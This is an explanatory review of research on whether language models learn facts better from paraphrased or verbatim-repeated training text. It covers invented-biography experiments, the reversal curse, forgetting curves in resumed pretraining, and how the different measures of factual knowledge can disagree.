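# Paraphrase versus repetition in how language models learn facts

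## What it means for a language model to learn a fact

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each continuation is. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A trained model can often name the capital of a country or the author of a novel without being given a document that states it, so the weights must encode the fact in some form.

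Developers can teach a model a fact by training it on the same sentence many times (verbatim repetition) or on many different statements of the fact (paraphrase). How much paraphrase helps matters to anyone who wants to teach a model a new body of knowledge or keep private or hazardous facts out of one. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments with conflicting results on whether paraphrase helps at all.

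### From text to weights

Models process text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. For every token in a training text, the model computes a probability from the tokens before it, and training lowers the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $t_i$ for the token at position $i$. The sum is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. An optimizer, the procedure that changes the weights, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the text more probable. Take the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." One update on it makes "October" somewhat more probable after that name and the words "born on". Nothing in the formula refers to people, dates or questions. If the model later answers a question about Anya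 correctly, that is a by-product.

The optimizer changes the weights once per batch, not after each text. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a batch as the set of examples used in one training iteration. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. For the open language models in the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), one epoch covers 5.93 trillion tokens, in batches of about 4 million tokens for the smaller model and 8 million for the larger. A six-sentence biography of under a hundred tokens would fill less than 1/40,000 of the smaller batch, and the epoch contains well over a million such batches. Small experiments can repeat their data many more times. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented Anya along with about 100,000 other people, and ran some of their models through the biographies 1,350 times.

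An exposure is one instance of a model training on a text that states a given fact. A model can have thousands of exposures to a famous fact within a single epoch, because thousands of documents state it. Each exposure has only a small effect. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented passages into the training data while a model was being trained. They found that the probability of the correct words rose slightly after each exposure, then declined.

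Only next-token prediction changes the weights, so a model can learn a fact only from texts that contain it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports a fairly direct test of this. Models trained only on anonymized text scored between 0.7 and 3.9 percent on LAMA, a benchmark of factual statements with a word missing, while ordinary models of the same sizes scored between 12.5 and 40.3 percent. But a model can sometimes infer a fact that no text states outright. In the invented biographies, a person's work city follows from their employer, so a model that has learned where Meta has its headquarters could infer that Anya works in Menlo Park without having read it.

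### One biography, four treatments

Anya's biography has six sentences, one for each fact: her birth date, her birth city (Princeton, New Jersey), her university (MIT), her major (Communications), her employer (Meta Platforms) and the city where she works. Suppose a model has read the biography once and a researcher wants to show it the same facts again. The table lists four ways to do this. The wording in the first three rows comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, and the newsletter in the fourth is made up.

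| Treatment | How the next exposure states the birth date | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim repetition | "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." | Nothing. All six sentences come back word for word. |
| Rewording | "Anya Briar Forger came into this world on October 2, 1996." | The other sentences change too (she "originated from" Princeton), but their order stays. |
| Reordering | "She came into this world on October 2, 1996." | This is now the fifth sentence, and the biography opens with her birthplace. |
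| Auxiliary view | "Which communications graduates went to Meta? Anya Briar Forger, for one, born in Princeton on October 2, 1996." | The genre, the purpose and the point of view. The text is now a column in an alumni newsletter. |

Rewording and reordering both count as paraphrase here, since the text remains a short biography with the same content. Allen-Zhu and Li tried them separately and together. In one variant, they shuffled the original six sentences without changing their wording.

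The term "auxiliary view" comes from Lee and colleagues, who treat paraphrase as linguistic variation within a single view. They observe that important documents usually have others written about them. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was followed by tutorials, blog posts and forum answers that explained the same ideas for different purposes. Lee and colleagues imitated this by having a language model rewrite research papers, court opinions and medical case reports as blog posts, textbook passages and forum-style questions with answers. In one example, a paper on a training method states that a term in its equations cancels, and in the forum version, a reader asks for the algebra and gets it.

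An auxiliary view of a research paper can spell out reasoning that the original condenses, but a birth date has no reasoning to spell out. Biographies therefore leave much less room for useful variation than research papers do, which matters when comparing results from the two.

### Reciting and answering

Suppose that after training, a researcher types "Anya Briar Forger was born on" and the model continues with the correct date. The researcher then types "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?" A person who could complete the sentence could also answer the question, but for the model the two prompts are different strings of tokens. The first appeared directly before the date in the training text, perhaps a thousand times, while the second may never have appeared at all.

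The first ability is verbatim memorization, in which the model reproduces the rest of a training text when given its beginning. The second is fact extraction, in which the model correctly answers a new question worded differently from the training text. A model can memorize a text verbatim and still be almost unable to extract facts from it, as happened with some of the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a single version of each biography.

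This observation predates today's large models. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, trained RoBERTa on 100,000 statements of the form "S was born in O", mixed with an equal number of "S died in O" statements so that the model could not succeed by pairing each person with one place. The model stored 98 percent of the statements, but it gave the right place for only 20 percent of queries worded "S is from O" and 32 percent of queries in question form. Adding an ellipsis lowered accuracy by only 3 points, so larger changes in wording did much more harm than small ones.

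When a model fails a question of this kind, either it stored the fact only weakly, or it stored the fact well but can't retrieve it from the new wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. The researchers trained one model on invented capitals in five formats (a statement, a question, a line of dialogue and so on) and a second model on the same capitals as plain statements only. They then trained both models identically on new capitals, using only plain statements. When prompted with "The capital of X is", both gave the right city almost every time. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a format that neither had met in training, the statement-only model got essentially none right, while the other got 97.7 percent right. As far as the researchers could measure, both models had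 stored the new facts equally well, but they differed in their earlier practice with formats. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a fact is missing from the weights.

### Three ways to measure learning

Studies in this field rely on three kinds of test.

To test recitation, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a training text and compares its continuation with the original. The prompt can be a few words or a long passage.

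**Closed-book questions** require the model to answer from its weights, with no document supplied. Scoring varies. Allen-Zhu and Li accept only an exact match with the correct answer, other researchers let a second language model judge correctness, and many use multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to pick the right answer, not produce it.

**Log-probability probes.** Here the model generates nothing. The researcher takes a sentence whose last words express the fact, and computes how probable the model finds those words:

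$$\ell = \sum_{j} \log P(a_j \mid \text{sentence so far}, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})$$

where $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the correct ending. One of the invented passages that Chang and colleagues used describes a government of Mars, and the probe measures the probability of "Zorgon's leadership" at the end of a sentence about political reform. They wrote probes at three distances from the training text: a sentence copied from it, a paraphrase of that sentence, and a sentence that combines several statements in the passage. A log-probability score is therefore not automatically a test of recitation, and one has to look at how the probe is worded.

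These probes are attractive because they are sensitive. Lee and colleagues resumed training a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with repeated copies of their source documents mixed in, and the average score on factual probes rose from −16.30 to −10.00. If these log probabilities use the natural logarithm, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct words grew about five-hundredfold but was still only near one in 22,000. By this measure the model learned a great deal, although it would hardly ever have produced those words by itself.

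The tests can also rank two models in opposite order. Lee and colleagues trained one model on repeated copies of the source documents and another only on auxiliary views of them. The second model scored worse on the factual probes (−11.99 against −10.00) but better on multiple-choice questions about the same facts (42.3 percent against 37.2). Its probe score was probably lower because the probes stay close to the wording of the source, which was not in its training data.

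Different measures of whether a model has learned a fact can also disagree within a single model. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model twenty invented facts one after another, each by repeating a single statement. In 54 cases the finished model failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median such case, the model retained 69 percent of the original gain in the statement's log-probability, and most of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. O'Neill and colleagues note that they tracked only one sentence per fact and did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

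*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of an answer as the share of pairs of correct and plausible incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a simple classifier trained on its internal states. For 9 percent of questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Whether the model "knows" the answer in those cases depends on how far one counts what a separately trained classifier finds as the model's own knowledge.

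Large commercial models show a similar gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among others, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. These models supplied 95 to 98 percent of the facts when given the original passage leading up to them, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when answering reworded questions without intermediate reasoning. Part of this gap comes from how the study defines stored and known facts, but it seems too large for the definitions to explain all of it. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of another set, two of which reverse the direction of the question.

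### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model learns more from rewordings of Anya's biography than from exact copies. The original is 80 tokens long and a typical rewording is 120, so ten copies contain 800 tokens and ten rewordings contain about 1,200. Matching the number of exposures gives the reworded condition 50% more text, while matching the number of tokens gives it fewer than seven exposures to the copies' ten. A study can't match both, and published studies differ in which one they match.

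Chang and colleagues matched the number of exposures, inserting each passage ten times, once every 100 training steps, either identical or reworded each time. This method suits short passages but makes little sense for auxiliary views, since a textbook chapter can be far longer than the passage it explains. Lee and colleagues therefore matched the number of tokens, adding extra copies of the source and its paraphrases to the other conditions. Those extra copies might have done damage and made the auxiliary views look good by contrast, so they reran the comparison with half as much added text and then with none. The auxiliary views kept a small lead. With no added text, models trained on them scored 39.9 percent on factual multiple-choice questions, against 38.0 percent for the repeated source.

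A third option is to match computation, usually measured in training steps. O'Neill and colleagues gave each fact 24 steps in both of their main conditions, and found that repeating one sentence moved the weights further than training on varied examples. Larger movements tend to erase more of what a model learned before. They acknowledge that some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore come from smaller weight changes. Counting training steps also leaves out the computation used to write the varied examples.

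Even a perfectly matched comparison can mislead, because a rewritten text differs from its source in more than wording. A language model usually does the rewriting, and it may remove clutter, state what the original only implied, or happen to use the phrases that the test looks for. This last problem is especially serious when related models write both the training texts and the test, as in the work of Lee and colleagues. They counted how often the target phrases occurred in each kind of text. The phrases were less common in the auxiliary views than in the source or its paraphrases, which is evidence against answer leakage.

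The training texts may also have revealed the *format* of the test, which that count does not measure. A forum-style question with its answer gives the model practice in answering questions, whatever the subject, and such practice can greatly improve its accuracy. In one condition, Jang and colleagues first trained a model on capitals that were all wrong, written as short "Capital of X: Y" entries, and then taught it the new capitals as plain statements. Its accuracy on the new capitals in two unfamiliar formats averaged 68 percent, against 1 percent for a model that had seen only statements, even though the entries contained no information about the facts in the test. Allen-Zhu and Li guarded against this effect by giving each model the same practice, whatever form its biographies had taken. They trained it on questions and answers about half of the invented people and tested it on the other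 half.

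## Models trained from scratch on invented biographies

When a language model trained on the web correctly answers "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?", it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have read the same question and answer on a quiz page. We can't tell which from the answer alone, because nobody can check every sentence of a web-scale training set. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing the people and training every model from random weights, so they knew every sentence each model had read. Their study, which they extended in 2024, reports a very large advantage for varied text.

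### The set-up

Each of the 100,000 people has a unique full name and the same six types of attribute as Anya. A program drew every attribute except the work city independently and at random, so Anya's major doesn't help predict her employer. Each attribute has about 50 sentence templates, and a biography averages 73 tokens.

A model with 124 million weights and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was first trained only on the biographies of all 100,000 people. It was then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of a particular task, using six questions and answers about each of 50,000 people. The test covered the other 50,000.

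To get biographies that looked less mechanical, Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, Meta's open language model, write a 50-word biography of each person from the same six facts. They trained a larger model, with 302 million weights, on these biographies.

The main conditions differed only in the biographies. In the basic condition each person had a single text, with the attributes in the same order for everyone. In others each person had up to five texts, with new templates, shuffled sentences or both. According to the appendix, training in all of the template-based conditions lasted 80,000 steps, or about 540 passes through one biography per person. A model with five texts per person was therefore trained on each text about 108 times, but it was exposed to Anya's birth date about as often as a model with one text per person. The match isn't exact, because some templates are longer than others,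 but extra training can't explain the gains.

### Wording, order and names

After pretraining on one fixed biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 percent of the time when it was given the same biographies again. Fine-tuning on questions about 50,000 of these people could make its answers about them nearly perfect, but it answered only 9.7 percent of questions about the other 50,000 correctly.

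| Biographies of each person | Texts per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, same sentence order for everyone | 1 | 9.7% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled once | 1 | 4.4% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 5 | 70% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order for everyone | 5 | 41% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 5 | 96.6% |

The study's abstract gives 0 percent for facts learned without variation, which seems to conflict with the 9.7 percent score. Two attributes, birth date and work city, account for about 8 of the 9.7 points. The model got 33 percent of birth dates right, and the birth date is the only attribute that always comes directly after the name. It got 13.8 percent of work cities right, but always answering "New York" would score 13.7 percent, because that share of the companies are headquartered there. On universities, majors and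 employers, the model scored between 1 and 4 percent.

Shuffling each person's sentences once took away the birth date's favorable position, and the average fell to 4.4 percent. The order then differed from one person to the next, but Anya's biography still appeared in the same form every time. Variation helps when it is among texts about the same person. Five orders of the same six sentences gave 70 percent, compared with 41 percent for five wordings in a fixed order, so varying the order helped more than varying the wording in this experiment.

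This is probably because the model can use all the preceding text to predict a fact. In the fixed biography, "Meta Platforms" always follows Anya's birth date, Princeton, MIT and Communications, so the model can predict the employer from that whole combination. Nothing in training forces it to connect the employer with her name, which is all that a question supplies.

The model can still use this shortcut when the biographies are reworded but the facts stay in the same order. With five such wordings, it answered 43.5 percent of the questions about majors, 30.9 percent of those about universities and 10.2 percent of those about employers. On work cities, which come last in the text, it did no better than guessing. Shuffling the facts removes the shortcut, because the employer sometimes comes first and only the name always precedes it. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of the networks' internal states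 support this account.

Another condition also fits this explanation. It kept the single biography and its order but replaced every "she" with "Anya Briar Forger". Accuracy rose from 2.3 to 63 percent on universities and from 1.1 to 50.5 percent on employers, without any new phrasing of the facts. "Paraphrase" is therefore a loose name for what helps in these experiments. Rewording that leaves the same facts between the name and the answer helps much less than a small edit that puts the name closer to the answer.

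The biographies don't need much variety. With two reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy on universities, majors, employers and work cities was already between 83 and 97 percent. Repeating a single biography more times didn't help. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model with 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 per person, for 1,350 passes over the single biographies, and it failed in the same way under every fine-tuning setting they tried.

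They mention in a footnote that translating biographies from English into French raised accuracy to about 40 percent, but give no details. Other languages may not help as much. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two languages at once and inserted invented facts a controlled number of times in each. They then estimated how much seeing a fact in one language improved answers in the other, compared with seeing it in the language of the question. In a 360-million-weight model, seeing it in the other language helped 0.9 percent as much for English and Arabic, and 1.9 percent as much for English and Russian. A 7-billion-weight model reached only 5.9 percent.

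Gaber and colleagues traced the problem to vocabulary. When they trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, the model transferred no knowledge between the copies. Translation into French may have worked as well as it did because French shares an alphabet with English, and names like "Anya Briar Forger" and "Meta Platforms" look the same in both.

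### Help from questions and from other people's biographies

In two further experiments, models could answer questions about people whose biographies never varied at all.

The first mixed the questions about half of the people into pretraining from the start, instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li call this mixed training. With a single fixed biography per person, the model reached 86.6 percent accuracy on questions about the other half, or 77.7 percent when Llama had written the biographies. Rewording the biographies made little further difference. Verbatim repetition therefore doesn't make a fact unusable by itself, but it did when the model had finished storing the facts before it was trained on any questions.

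The model learned in an odd order, becoming good first at the questions it was training on, then at the biographies of the same people, and only later at the biographies and questions of everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies to pass the test. Questions and answers made up 80 percent of the training text, far more than is normal, and smaller shares worked less well. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the original Llama took about 2 percent of its training text from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes a method that trains models on machine-written questions together with machine-written documents, and links the method's success to these findings.

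In the second experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept the timing the same but added another 100,000 invented people, whom they call celebrities, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people kept one biography each, with its sentences shuffled once. The model trained on all the biographies, then on questions about the celebrities only, and was tested on questions about the original people. Its accuracy was 86.8 percent, up from 4.4 percent without the celebrities, although the original people's biographies were the same in both cases. With the biographies written by Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent.

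The people in the test probably also had fewer exposures than before. The celebrities supplied five of every six texts. If the program sampled evenly across texts and trained for the usual 80,000 steps, each unvaried biography came up about 90 times, down from 540. (The appendix assigns the one-sixth share to the celebrities, which looks like a slip.)

The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to link facts to a person's name, and then to have done so for everyone. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support. The researchers trained small models on similar biographies and tested them on wordings held back from training for each person. The models first learned which dates and cities are common, then made no progress for a long time before they began to learn about individuals. During this plateau, they were developing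 the internal connections that carry information from a name to the place where the model predicts a fact. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Once a model has built these connections on a few familiar people, it can apparently use them for the rest. However, the study varied how often people appeared, not how many wordings each person had.

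The celebrity effect was smaller when the unvaried biographies kept a fixed sentence order, or repeated the full name in every sentence while the celebrities' texts did not. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities with text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved but it still struggled to answer questions about the invented people. The varied text therefore had to resemble the unvaried biographies to help much.

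### What rewording leaves out

Even in the most varied biographies in these experiments, the full name comes before the facts and every date has the form "October 2, 1996". In a companion study on what models can do with stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li found that fixed patterns like these limit which questions a model can answer.

In their slides for that study, a model that stated people's full birth dates with 100 percent accuracy got only 20 percent right when asked for the year alone. In training, the year had always come after the month and day, and the model seems to have needed to produce those first. The same happened with employers and work cities. The model answered questions like "Which company and where did Anya Briar Forger work for?" with 98 percent accuracy, but only 5 percent when they began "Where and which company". The full paper reports this pattern for biographies in which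 the employer always comes before the work city, and finds that random shuffling removes it.

Models also did poorly at simple reasoning about stored facts, even when trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. After practice on 50,000 people, a model correctly identified which of two people had the higher-ranked major 53.9 percent of the time, barely above the 50.5 percent expected from guessing. It was right 99.6 percent of the time when it first wrote down both majors.

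Models failed most completely when they had to recall facts in reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li asked them to name a person from a description, such as the person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Accuracy was near zero, even when a first name was enough. It was still near zero for models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person with the full name in every sentence. Training on reversed questions about half of the people, whether during or after pretraining, did not help models answer such questions about the other half. Models up to 5.5 times larger, trained on up to 5 million people with a far greater variety of wordings, also failed. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the facts before the name.

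At about the same time, *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the same failure in large models that had already trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. Each of these 60 facts appeared in 30 paraphrases. Another 30 facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts of this kind are reversible.

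| Order in training | Questions in the same direction | Questions in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model could score zero despite partial learning, so Berglund and colleagues also measured the probabilities that models assigned to names. Given a description, all 12 fine-tuned models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. But GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt.

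They suggest that the cause lies in how training works. An update on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the description more probable after the name, but it doesn't involve predicting the name from the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. If the training data contain only forward statements, the weights that would carry the reverse association stay at zero, and the model gives the right answer the same score as every wrong one. This agrees with the probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured.

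Evidence from public facts is weaker but supports the same conclusion. When asked to name a parent of each of 1,000 actors and other celebrities, GPT-4 succeeded 79 percent of the time. Given the parent's name, it named the child in only 33 percent of cases, even though one success in ten attempts counted. Berglund and colleagues didn't know what GPT-4 had read, so they treat this result as tentative. A famous person's parents are mostly mentioned in texts about the famous person, and one would expect a rate like 33 percent if only some of these facts appear on the web in both directions. GPT-4 is also an old model by now, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers can sometimes reach the answer indirectly. Allen-Zhu and Li describe how GPT-4 already did this to find the Bible verse before a given one. It wrote down the verse number, subtracted one and recited the verse with that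 number.

Researchers have found several remedies for the reversal curse, all of which change what the model has to predict. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forward and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text suffer less from the problem.

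Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several such training methods. They conclude that a method works only if it makes the model predict the name itself at some point during training. Even then, the model appears to store "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries rather than as one fact it can recall in either direction.

A paraphrase can keep the content of a sentence and change only the order, so that the description comes first and the name last. The number of paraphrases is therefore a poor predictor of which questions a model will be able to answer. Thirty paraphrases that begin with the name don't help the model answer the reverse question, which gives the description and asks for the name. A single text that ends with the name might help more if it is repeated often enough.

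### From invented people to models trained on the web

One well-controlled case is enough to show that a model can recite a fact perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li found this pattern with two network designs and both kinds of biography, and they report similar results at a scale of 1 billion weights and 20 million people. The sizes of the effects, such as 9.7 and 96.6 percent, may not hold in other settings, because every text in these experiments was a short biography, every fact was equally common and the model had read nothing else.

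Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, changed the last of these conditions by mixing the same kind of biographies into ordinary web text. They chose a new template for each sentence and a new sentence order at every exposure. Despite this variation, a model with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter or less of its training text. Its accuracy began to rise once their share passed 30 percent. For a model with 410 million weights and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30 percent share to 80 percent at a 40 percent share.

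Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20 percent of the training text, the smaller model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing, although the test used the same templates as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which trained only on biographies, needed only 540 exposures to each.

Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss most by using its weights for the patterns of web text, and a model learns the rare biographies only if they appear often enough or it is large enough. They propose two remedies, dropping some of the biographies so that the rest appear more often, and adding rewritten versions in a more compact form. The second remedy doesn't depend on variety, because shorter texts fit more repetitions of each fact into the same number of tokens. They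 also warn that a small model's score on a narrow body of facts may be almost useless for predicting how a larger model would do.

The length of training matters too. An average of 540 exposures is high, since many facts on the web appear only a handful of times. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied the downside of variety when training is short. They trained tiny networks on 100 "facts", each a pair of arbitrary tokens, which they inserted into random sequences from ten templates. This let them vary the surrounding tokens and the position of the fact separately, and control how many templates each fact appeared in.

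With more variety, the networks learned the facts more slowly, even in familiar templates. Given enough training, networks that saw plenty of variety could recall a fact in a template that was new for that fact, but some that saw little variety never could, however long they trained. When training stopped early, an intermediate amount of variety worked best. Two studies could therefore disagree about paraphrase simply because one trained for longer. Batch size may also matter. Allen-Zhu and Li's batches held about 49,000 tokens, while those in a full-scale training run hold millions.

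The celebrity effect suggests that if a model has already learned from varied web texts about many people to associate facts with names, rewording one more person's biography should add much less than it did for a model trained from scratch. However, text from Wikipedia and books didn't help in Allen-Zhu and Li's test, and a private record or technical report may be unlike anything that appears on the web in many versions. Experiments on invented people alone can't determine how much rewording adds for a web-trained model, because that depends on its earlier training data.

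## Facts inserted into a running pretraining

In a commercial language model's pretraining data, most facts appear only briefly among trillions of tokens about other things. To study learning under those conditions without paying for many full training runs, researchers take a model partway through pretraining, add new facts to its next batches and continue training. In some of these experiments, paraphrase has almost no advantage over repetition, although its advantage is large in models trained only on biographies.

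### Ten exposures to a government of Mars

Chang and colleagues used OLMo, an early model in the same open family as Olmo 3. Its developers had published intermediate checkpoints, the state of the optimizer and the exact order of the training texts, so Chang and colleagues could resume training almost as if it had never stopped. They resumed it from checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight model taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and from checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model at similar stages.

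GPT-4 wrote 120 invented passages, including the one about the government of Mars. Forty appeared ten times with identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another 40 followed the same schedule with new wording each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Ordinary pretraining text filled the rest of each batch. After these 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 without the passages.

Chang and colleagues tracked 15 log-probability probes per passage and defined two measures. Effectivity is the immediate gain from one exposure. The optimizer carries part of each update over into later steps, so the gain builds up over a short period, and they take the highest value within 50 steps of the exposure as its peak:

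$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak }i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{before }i})$$

Here $\ell(q;\theta)$ is the log-probability of the correct ending of probe $q$ under weights $\theta$, and $i$ counts the exposures. Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{last peak}+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{last peak}}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}$$

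If a probe was at −12 before the first exposure, −8 at the last peak and −10 some time later, its retainability at that point would be 0.5.

Repeating identical passages improved the model's performance on all three kinds of probe more than paraphrases did, including the probes that reworded a sentence and those that combined several statements. The model then forgot the identical passages faster, and 2,000 steps into the run performance was similar in the two conditions. One clear effect of paraphrasing was that the model improved almost as much on reworded sentences as on copied ones. Immediate gains were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but they did not grow with the amount of text a model had already been trained on.

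The design gave identical copies some advantage. Chang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to paraphrase "clearly and concisely", and in the example they print, the paraphrase is much shorter than the original. The probes measure the probability of exact phrases from the original, such as "Zorgon's leadership" and "Mars' inhabitants". That paraphrase lacks at least four of the five phrases tested by the copied-sentence probes, and it omits the statement about the inhabitants' wellbeing entirely. A model trained on identical copies saw each phrase ten times. The three conditions also used different passages, so some of the difference could come from their content. And since Chang and colleagues never had the models generate answers, equal scores at the end don't show that the models could answer questions equally well.

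### How quickly the gain fades

When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak, the points fell close to a straight line. They summarize it as

$$\Delta \mathcal{R} \approx -a \cdot \log\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

where $a$, the decay constant, says how fast the gain fades between steps $t_1$ and $t_2$. For the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, on copied sentences, $a$ was 0.25 for identical passages and 0.21 for paraphrases.

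The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but its other numbers show that it is 10. For the identical passages, the fitted line reaches zero at a "log(Tokens)" value of 11.02. With base 10 that is 105 billion tokens, or about 25,000 steps. With natural logarithms it would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single batch. The slope also fits base 10. Tracing the line back from zero at 25,000 steps to the first step gives a retainability of 1.1, close to the 1 at which it must start, whereas a natural-log slope would give 2.5.

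Between steps 100 and 1,000 after the last peak, the ratio $t_2/t_1$ is 10 and its logarithm is 1, so the model lost 25 percent of its original gain on the identical passages and 21 percent on the paraphrases. Between steps 100 and 200, it lost only about 7.5 and 6.3 percent, respectively.

These differences are small. According to the fitted lines, after 1,500 steps the model had kept about 31 percent of its gain from identical passages and about 33 percent of its gain from paraphrases. The gap between the two gains would have narrowed even if the model had forgotten both at the same rate. For example, if gains of 3 and 2 both shrink to a third of their size, the gap between them falls from 1 to a third. The similar final levels are therefore weak evidence that gains from paraphrases last longer.

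The pattern is uneven across other models and stages. Each cell gives the decay constant for identical passages, then for paraphrases. A lower constant means slower forgetting.

| Model and training | Copied sentence | Reworded sentence | Combined statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 170 billion tokens | 0.26 / 0.20 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.14 |
| 7B, 500 billion tokens | 0.25 / 0.21 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
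| 7B, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.20 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| 1B, 494 billion tokens | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
| 1B, 1.5 trillion tokens | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.15 |
| 7B, 500 billion tokens, small batches | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.26 |

Paraphrases had the lower constant in ten of the fifteen comparisons at the normal batch size. The exceptions include the most thoroughly trained 7-billion-weight model, which forgot paraphrases faster on the probes that combine statements. The advantage disappears in the last row, where batches were a sixteenth of the usual size. The published error margins are around 0.002, but they appear to measure how well a line fits the averaged points, not how much the constants would change with another 40 passages.

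The difference in forgetting was much larger in a different kind of experiment. O'Neill and colleagues repeated their test on a second set of twenty invented facts, teaching them one after another to a finished model. The model answered 2.9 percent of questions about the earlier facts correctly if each fact had been taught as a single repeated statement, and 36.8 percent if it had been taught through varied examples. However, this measure doesn't distinguish forgetting how to answer questions about a fact from never having learned how.

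### Exposures too far apart to add up

Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can accumulate knowledge of a fact only if the fact reappears before the fitted line reaches zero, while some of the gain from the last exposure remains. At longer intervals, each gain is lost before the next exposure, however long training goes on. They call the longest interval that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why language models know so little about obscure subjects.

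The estimated threshold for identical passages and copied sentences is 105 billion tokens, so a fact would need about 14 evenly spaced exposures over 1.5 trillion tokens to stay within it. The model would still learn the fact very slowly, because the same line implies that half of each gain is lost after about 250 steps, or one billion tokens. Paraphrase raised the estimate to 234 billion tokens for copied sentences but lowered it from 95 billion to 87 billion for reworded ones.

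The threshold is an extrapolation. Chang and colleagues followed the models for about 1,500 steps and extended the line to 25,000. They describe the relationship as a power law, but the equation they fitted is logarithmic. A quantity that decays by a true power law never reaches zero, so there would be no threshold, only facts that accumulate too slowly to be useful. A direct test would vary the interval between exposures, which was always 100 steps in this study. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and vary between types of facts.

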